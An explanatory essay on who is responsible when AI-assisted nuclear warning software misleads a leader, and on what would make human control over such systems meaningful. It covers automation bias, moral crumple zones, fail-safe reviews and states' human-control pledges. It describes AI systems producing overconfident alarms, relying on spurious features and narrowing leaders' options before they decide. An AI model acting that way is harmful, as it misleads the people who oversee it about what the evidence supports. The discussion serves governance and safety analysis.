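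Some responsibility gaps may be welcome. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* disputes the assumption that societies must close all of them. When every option is terrible, letting a machine choose could spare someone the burden of deciding. This argument suits a nuclear launch poorly, because that burden may be what makes a leader wait.

### A leader and a 99 per cent warning

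Suppose software combines satellite and radar data and reports a 99 per cent probability that missiles are on their way. The warning officers see nothing that contradicts the report and pass it on. The leader has six minutes to decide, believes the report and orders a launch, but there is no attack.

A person made this decision, but Sparrow noted that a version of the responsibility gap he described arises whenever the person who makes the final decision depends on an AI for the evidence. A fighter pilot who fires at an icon marked as hostile is in much the same position. So is the clinician in *Diffused responsibility* who disagrees with a program's treatment advice but follows it because it has always been right before, and harms the patient.

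On Matthias's account, responsibility depends largely on whether the software worked as its makers said it would. If the reports it rates 99 per cent certain are right 99 times in 100, the people who chose to rely on it accepted that one in 100 would be false, and the leader can't complain of being misled. If such reports are right only half the time, the 99 per cent figure was wrong, and the people who produced it share responsibility for the leader's false belief.

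One assumption could cause an error of that size. If the programmers set the prior chance of an attack too high, the software will overestimate the chance of an attack after every warning, as the overconfident officers did in the earlier Bayes' rule example. Somebody chose that assumption, perhaps years earlier, and the leader never saw it.

Even if the 99 per cent figure had been correct, the leader might still have been wrong to launch, because the earlier calculation of expected losses could require a higher probability. The software's error may therefore excuse the leader for believing that an attack was under way, but not for deciding that this belief justified a launch. A leader who launched on the same evidence and turned out to be right would have taken the same risk.

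### Command, shared blame and signing in advance

Filler would hold the leader responsible for the launch. The US Navy holds a captain responsible for a negligent collision even if she was asleep, because she had to build a crew that could run the ship safely without her. Filler considers trusting an algorithm without question no better than ordering fire on an unverified report. He warns that a confident prediction of attack can become a "synthetic scapegoat" that lets leaders feel the technology forced them to strike.

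This is clear and makes excuses difficult. But a captain can inspect her ship and train her crew, while a president may have just taken office and inherited software that an earlier government ordered. Under Filler's own rule, nobody may use a system unless they can reliably understand how it will behave in the situation they face. A president who never asks how the warning software could fail has neglected a duty, and so have the officials who installed it without finding out.

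In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke spreads responsibility more widely, through the military chain of command. Riesen would add the engineers and contractors, and even an international body if it had set too lax a limit on errors. He thinks sharing the blame is a good thing. If a commander and a panel would make the same terrible mistake, he prefers that the panel decide, because each member bears less of the blame. He compares blame to pain, which he thinks is disproportionately worse when one person bears it all.

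But people don't reduce their own blame by sharing it. If three people roll a boulder onto a house, each is responsible for all the deaths inside. Sharing responsibility may also make people careless, as it seems to have done with some of Skitka's students. Riesen accepts that drone pilots could become careless in this way but says an autonomous weapon cannot. The people who pass on the 99 per cent report still could.

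Another answer is for the designers, developers and users of an autonomous weapon to willingly accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including what nobody can predict. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed this in 2022 and called it a "moral gambit". The institution would have to give these people a system they can interpret, full information about its risks, and regular audits. In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) examines whether the proposal would work.

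The proposal closes the gap by consent, since an official who has accepted responsibility in advance for unexpected outcomes cannot later plead surprise. But Taddeo and Blanchard allow this only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones the official would be risking other people's lives. On their view, nobody could accept responsibility for an automated nuclear launch in this way. The idea still shows what was missing in the case of the misinformed leader, where nobody had accepted responsibility for the 99 per cent figure.

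Chomanski doubts that signing would mean much in practice. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody. American military justice also depends on commanders, who have little reason to pursue cases that might expose their own errors.

Chomanski thinks that if militaries did enforce responsibility, they would risk the opposite problem of officials becoming too cautious. He cites a supervisor at the US drug regulator who agreed that the evidence for a new form of insulin was compelling but refused to approve it after a four-month review. The supervisor feared how such a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

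Fear of blame could lead a warning officer to report a nuclear attack they doubt is real, rather than make them too cautious about a launch. Dismissing a real attack would look unforgivable, whereas others could still catch a false alarm that the officer passed on. If everyone reasons this way, the warning will reach the leader even though several people doubted it.

### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, blame often falls on the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology instead.

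The control room at Three Mile Island had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters, but a front-page headline two weeks after the accident blamed it primarily on human error. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

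Elish does not deny that these operators made serious mistakes, but she objects that the people who designed their displays, set their working conditions or delayed repairs attracted much less attention. Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it.

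If the 99 per cent warning had led only to a near-miss, the obvious crumple zone would be the duty officer who passed it on. If it had led to a launch, the crumple zone might be the leader, whose advisers had presented a frightening number and a list of strikes. But a leader has more power than the Air France pilots did. The leader could have refused to launch, or changed the launch policy during months or years in office.

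Elish studies public blame and not who deserves it, so her concept is a warning against blaming only the nearest person. It does not settle how much blame anyone should bear. For the mistaken launch, a reasonable division would be:

| Who | Responsible for | What might reduce the blame |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | Launching when it was possible to wait, and not having asked how the software could fail | Advisers hid its weaknesses |
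| Warning officers | Keeping quiet about any doubts they had | They could not see how the software reached its figure |
| Engineers | The hidden assumption, and claiming more confidence than their tests supported | They reported the limits and officials ignored them |
| Officials who approved the software | Putting it into service without an independent check | The engineers misled them |
| Governments that set the launch policy | Letting a few minutes of sensor data decide | They had no secure way to retaliate later |

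The machine is not in the table because it cannot answer for the error it caused. One party's responsibility does not reduce another's, so proving that the engineers were negligent would not make the leader's decision to launch any less reckless.

### When nobody may be left to judge

People usually hold someone responsible after the event to punish them, to compensate the victims or to explain what happened. When individual blame is hard to assign, a state can sometimes take responsibility instead. Leveringhaus notes that the United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and went on a shooting rampage. A state that had lost its cities in a nuclear war could hardly pay such compensation.

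The leader in the example, who expects the capital to be gone within half an hour, would also have little reason to fear a later trial or election. Courts and voters survive near-misses, and might survive a mistaken launch against a country that could not retaliate. In the worst case, though, responsibility has to influence the decision before the launch.

Leveringhaus points out that people can be responsible for what is still to come as well as for what has already happened, as when their job is to supervise or control something. Filler similarly argues that when events move too fast for people to react, commanders exercise responsibility earlier, when they design a system, set its limits and authorise its use. For the warning software, this could mean that engineers record the assumed chance of an attack where users can see it. A named official could sign a statement of which tests support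 the 99 per cent figure and when officers should disregard it. The purchase contract could give independent examiners the right to try to fool the software before the military accepts it.

The leader is responsible for deciding in calm times whether any warning could justify a launch and, if so, how much evidence would be needed. Voters can judge that policy only before a nuclear war, and only if the government tells them what it is. The US government's deliberate ambiguity about launch on warning therefore makes it harder for voters to hold anyone to account.

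The Kabul case suggests that the military should not be the only judge of whether its officials have met these duties. A committee of legislators with access to secret material could question the official who signed, and press for the removal of anyone who had signed a false statement, even if no false alarm had occurred. It would need to treat honest mistakes more gently, because Sagan found that operators who expected blame hid their errors. If the committee punished every reported fault, people would soon stop reporting them.

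## What would make human control more than a formality?

Legislators who oversee a warning system need to know whether the officers who check it judge each case independently or simply accept its answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and that an officer who judges independently misses 1 in 100 of its errors. Both then fail once in 100,000 cases. If the officer instead accepts half of the system's errors, both fail once in 2,000 cases, fifty times as often.

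The calculation multiplies two numbers:

chance that both fail = chance that the machine errs × share of its errors that the person accepts

A person checking a machine's answers may miss far more of its errors than their ordinary error rate suggests. An officer who would judge 99 per cent of cases correctly alone may still accept half of the machine's errors after seeing its answer first. Half is a reasonable assumption, since the students in Skitka's study followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions they received.

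| Machine errs | Person accepts | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 1 in 100 errors | 1 in 100,000 cases |
| 1 in 1,000 cases | half of the errors | 1 in 2,000 cases |
| 1 in 10,000 cases | half of the errors | 1 in 20,000 cases |
| 1 in 10,000 cases | every error | 1 in 10,000 cases |

A more reliable machine can make the person and machine together less safe. In the last row, the machine is ten times as reliable as in the first, but mistakes get through ten times as often because the person has stopped checking it.

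A person who checks properly will also reject some right answers. If the machine is wrong about once in 1,000 answers and an officer wrongly rejects 1 in 100 of the right ones, the officer will make about ten wrong rejections for every machine error. On an air-defence battery under attack, each wrong rejection could let a missile through. For a nuclear launch, it is worth accepting these wrong rejections to catch the machine's errors, as long as the state can still retaliate later.

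### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control means that a person has the knowledge, time and power to decide otherwise. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments adopted it before anyone had explained it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters.

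Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is also their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see good reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to do it, because the process behind their behavior doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these two tests into conditions for a machine and the people around it, and they consider both necessary.

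The first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the facts that matter and to the relevant human reasons for acting, so that its behaviour would change if either did. Their example of failing to track the facts is a television viewer during a Wimbledon final. Rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final between the same players. The viewer sees Roger Federer win, believes he has won this year's final, and switches off. Federer later wins the real match, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have held it even if he had lost. NORAD's display had a similar fault in November 1979, when it showed a simulated attack unconnected to what the Soviet Union was doing.

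Software that learns from examples can appear to work while relying on the wrong feature. One program seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A missile-warning program might likewise have learned some accidental feature of test launches, and it would get every test right until that feature was missing.

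The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. They must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be the one who presses the button. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

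### A president with six minutes

Suppose that a president has resolved never to launch on an alarm that only one kind of sensor supports. If the warning software reports a 90 per cent probability of attack without showing where the figure came from, the president can't tell whether that reason applies, so the system cannot respond to it. Nor can the system respond to a good reason to wait for explosions if the options on the screen are all strikes. After launch, it cannot respond to new reasons, such as a radar report that arrives in the seventh minute, because the missiles cannot be recalled.

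Tracing is harder still. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires someone who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use, and nobody in this case does both. A president who expects to answer for a launch but has never asked how the software estimates probabilities would be like the commanders, and the engineers who chose the software's assumptions would be like the programmers.

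Nobody can fix this in six minutes, but a president could do so beforehand. Airliners carry systems that steer them away from a collision faster than a pilot can react. Van den Hoven holds that before pilots depend on such a system, they should check, or have others check, that it will let them do what they ought to do, and that its designers should make this check possible. In calm times, a president can examine the warning system, set the standard of evidence and have "wait" put on the list of options. A president who has done this has more control than one who freely picks a strike from an unfamiliar screen.

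But officials can overestimate what they understand. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether staff could switch it off in time and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage all this merely because a procedure tells them to. A president has many other duties and so has less time than a general to learn these things.

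Meaningful control also does not make a decision good. A leader who understood every part of the system and knowingly launched an unprovoked attack could satisfy both conditions. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials from some states without nuclear weapons fear demanding human control of these weapons may look like approval of human decisions to use them.

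### Evidence that people can question

Independent sensors prevent one faulty instrument from looking like an attack. American officials say their option to launch before enemy warheads land depends on warning from several independent sensors. This protection works only if the data from each sensor stay separate until they reach the person who decides. If one program merges the data, officers should also have a direct feed from each sensor. SAC and the Pentagon had such feeds in 1979 and noticed within a minute that they did not match the merged data.

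The main drawback of requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before responding is the delay. Ground radar detects a missile later than a satellite does, and a missile from a nearby submarine might land before radar could confirm it. A government that followed the rule strictly would then have to absorb the first explosions before it responded. A government that can't accept that hasn't really adopted the rule, and should tell the officers who must apply it.

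Showing uncertainty and sources prevents a different mistake, presenting an estimate to the president as a fact. A useful display would give the number of missiles, which sensors reported them, which should have but did not, and the chance of an attack assumed before the alarm. It could also show how the chance that the alarm is right changes with that assumption. In the earlier crisis example, a different assumption cut that chance from 91 per cent to about 50. A president who saw both figures would know that the sensor data alone did not establish whether an attack was under way.

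More information takes longer to read, and explanations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. So designers would have to test the display on tired people in a hurry, and keep whatever helps them reject false alarms.

### Doubters and drills

A government could give one officer the job of arguing that a warning is false, so that everyone on a conference call doesn't assume someone else has tested it. On the *Vincennes*, an officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody was assigned to follow this up. The officer assigned to challenge a warning would need separate access to the sensor data, no other duties during an alarm, and the right to speak to the president before any order.

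How much this would add depends on the doubter's independence. If officers accept half of the machine's errors and a doubter independently accepts 1 in 10 of the errors they accept, mistakes get through once in 20,000 cases, compared with once in 2,000 before. A doubter who looks at the same screen and reasons in the same way adds almost nothing, as Skitka's pairs of students suggest. Colleagues may also stop listening to someone whose job is to object every time. Rotating the role might help, as might rewarding the doubter for finding specific faults in the evidence. The case for assigned doubt in nuclear warning is plausible, but it rests on experience from other settings.

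Training with false alarms lets officers see the system fail, which they rarely do when it has performed well for years. The drills should also simulate real attacks that look doubtful, or crews will learn to dismiss every alarm. The president should take part too, because the officers' scepticism is of little use if the person making the final decision has never practised doubting a warning.

Drills can themselves cause false alarms. The 1979 alarm began when a simulated attack appeared on the live display, so the exercise system must have no connection to the real one. An enemy who noticed a drill might also mistake it for preparation for a real attack.

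### Time to wait

All these measures reduce the chance that people believe a false alarm, while ending launch on warning limits the consequences if they do. Under a policy of waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, officers, doubters and a president could all believe a false alarm without starting a war, because half an hour later no explosions would have occurred.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about self-driving cars. If engineers can't build a car that deals safely with cyclists, the authorities can give such cars a separate lane, so the difficult situation never arises. In nuclear warning, waiting similarly removes the need for a leader to judge an uncertain alarm within minutes.

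In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. This would be riskiest for a state without secure submarines, which might lose both its missiles and its leaders before it could respond.

Governments seem to be moving toward launch-on-warning postures. Su and colleagues find that states with such postures appear to hold to them more firmly than before. The United States says that China may be adopting one, and a retired Chinese colonel claimed in 2020 that his country could retaliate before enemy warheads landed. AI may add to the pressure, because a state that had planned to wait may feel safer launching early if AI helps an enemy find its submarines and mobile missiles. Limiting AI in the state's own warning systems would not remove that incentive, which comes from the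 enemy's AI.

### How much should AI do?

The argument for using AI in nuclear warning is a serious one. Su and colleagues note that it could process sensor data much faster, giving leaders more time, and Agahi thinks it could improve how officers verify and present information. Shanahan observes that many experts who warn that AI could destabilise nuclear relations also think it might steady them in some ways.

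In the earlier crisis example, the system gave 100 false alarms in a million days, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. If AI cut the false alarms to ten without missing more attacks, 99 per cent would be correct.

It is hard to know whether the improvement is real. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that nuclear command offers little data for training such a system or measuring its accuracy, and that a system that does well in simulation may perform poorly in use. Operators could run it beside the existing system for several years without acting on its output. Because routine reports are frequent, as they were in 1980, this would show fairly soon whether the AI correctly classifies harmless events as harmless, but not whether it would identify an attack.

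Kimball's proposed limits leave room for such a trial. He would keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, which prevents a software error from becoming an order. He would also bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or devising new ones during a war. This prevents software from narrowing a president's choices before the president sees them.

The second limit also carries a risk. If an attack fits none of the prepared plans, a president who can't adapt them quickly might choose a larger strike than necessary. Human planners can reduce that risk by preparing more small and delayed options in peacetime. People can at least check warning software's reports against what was actually there, but nobody can score advice about which cities or bases to strike, and language models gave unstable answers when researchers asked them such questions. The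 case for keeping AI out of planning is therefore stronger than the case for keeping it out of warning.

Speed is another reason for limits. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned in 2023 that people may not have enough time to verify the output of systems used in nuclear command, control and communications. It also described a loop in which each side's software treats the other side's reaction as new evidence of danger and responds to it. One state can slow its own responses, but its rival's will continue at the same speed unless the rival slows them too.

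### Fail-safe reviews

Each of these safeguards can decay or interfere with another, and a fail-safe review checks for both problems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) defines such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. According to Su and colleagues, the United States conducted one in 2022. A good review of the Thule radar might have examined what would happen if the bomber monitoring it crashed.

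The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear states to conduct reviews that account for AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that human judgement was central and that tests could show whether equipment worked. Any of these assumptions may now be false. Reviewers would have to trace every route by which AI output could reach the president, including intelligence summaries written outside the nuclear system. Su and colleagues add that reviews should cover technical failures in the models and threats to their data.

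Reviewers may be hard to find, since few people understand both nuclear operations and advanced AI. Their findings may also no longer apply if a contractor later retrains the model, so a government would need to repeat the relevant tests after each significant change. That would slow down useful updates, including security repairs.

Reviewers need independence as much as expertise. Someone at Malmstrom altered the evidence before investigators could report on it, and people who inspect their own command face the same temptation. Reviewers should be able to inspect equipment without warning and report to people outside the military, though sharing their findings more widely makes it more likely that an enemy will learn where the weaknesses are.

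### What states have promised

The table of nuclear states' promises draws on the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The table's last column gives each state's vote on a UN resolution of December 2025.

| State | Promise about human control | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions (2022, repeated in May 2026) | Against |
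| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) | Against |
| France | Human control and involvement in all critical actions (2022, with Britain and the United States) | Against |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Abstained |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) | Abstained |
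| Pakistan | Supports meaningful human control over decisions on use | Abstained |
| Israel | No known promise | Against |
| North Korea | No known promise | Against |

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed together that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such statement China had made with the United States, but it was a single sentence with no procedure for carrying it out.

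American law contains a narrower commitment. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that people must take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons, however the military uses AI. The policy does not cover how the president reaches the decision.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including any parts that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that such systems will not initiate decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear state voted for it.

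Mennesson and Harjani report the reasons. Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear states had done so among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text did not reflect the benefits AI could bring to NC3. Pakistan, which abstained, said the resolution overlooked AI risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run and disclose their systems.

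The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the opportunities the text describes concern nuclear disarmament. But the resolution does not prohibit AI in warning systems, so a state could support it and still pursue the benefits of using it there. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia and the United States opposed that one too, but Britain and France did not, which suggests that Britain and France objected to the nuclear text in particular.

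Diplomacy in 2026 produced more calls for action but no agreed rules. The conference that reviewed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that talks on autonomous weapons closed in November with an agreement that left open whether any future measures would be binding. On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) notes that all nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting.

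### The advice before the decision

A government could keep most of these promises even if AI shaped nearly everything the president knew. Software could classify the sensor data, a chatbot could summarise the intelligence, and another program could shorten the list of strikes before the president read the result and gave the order. This would satisfy the US–China statement, because a person made the decision, and the principle in American law, because people carried it out.

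The joint promise of 2022 is better because the word "informing" seems to cover advice. But Su and colleagues point out that states have not said which actions are "critical" or what human involvement in them requires. The analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship was involved, and if pasting the chatbot's answer into a report counts as human control, the promise excludes very little.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons had centred on keeping a human in the loop. That focus made sense when people mainly feared a machine that could launch by itself, but it fits current practice less well. Kimball quotes the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission and help to interpret large streams of data. STRATCOM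 helps to choose nuclear targets, so its use of AI in analysis can affect a president's options even if no AI operates inside the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3).

A promise of human control would be more useful if it set rules for the steps that lead up to a decision. For instance, a state could promise that no nuclear warning will reach its leader through AI alone, that a person will write every option, and that every briefing will identify any passage a machine drafted. These rules are easier to break by accident than a ban on automatic launch, because they apply to thousands of people every day, but they are easier for an auditor to test than a general promise of control.

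Russia objects to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. The objection suits a state that wants no new obligations, but it is a fair criticism of the wording, and specific steps would answer it.

### Could anyone verify compliance?

Real human control is harder to verify than the number of missile silos, which can be counted from satellite images. Even an inspector in the command centre would have trouble telling whether an officer had understood the warning and weighed the evidence or had just approved the computer's recommendation, because the officer presses the same button either way. A state could also easily change its software after the inspector left, and opening the code to rivals could show them how to fool it.

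Physical limits offer more hope, because inspectors might confirm that no cable or radio link joins a warning computer to the equipment that sends launch orders. But they would have to examine some of a state's most secret sites, and they could never be sure they had seen every link. Kimball proposes a milder arrangement, in which nuclear states regularly tell a standing group of governmental experts how they use AI and what they do about the risks. The General Assembly asked only for voluntary information that does not harm national security. Such reports would let states compare practices, but they would not expose a state that lied.

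Unverified promises still have some value. Every nuclear state has its own reasons to avoid launching by mistake, so it has less to gain from cheating than it would under a limit on missiles. A published rule also gives officials something to cite when a contractor or commander proposes to remove a human check. The incentive to keep a promise is weaker where AI would speed up decisions, because a government may believe that deciding faster makes it safer.

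Governments can measure human control over their own systems in ways that outsiders cannot. Examiners could plant errors in exercises, without telling the crews which cases were false, and count how many the officers accept. If the officers accepted none of 300 planted errors, the rule of three would suggest that they accept fewer than about 1 in 100, the figure in the first row of the opening table. If they accepted none of 30, it would suggest only that they accept fewer than about 1 in 10. Officers might behave differently if they thought the missiles were real, so the result would be only a guide. A government could publish it without revealing how its sensors work, although its rivals could not verify it.
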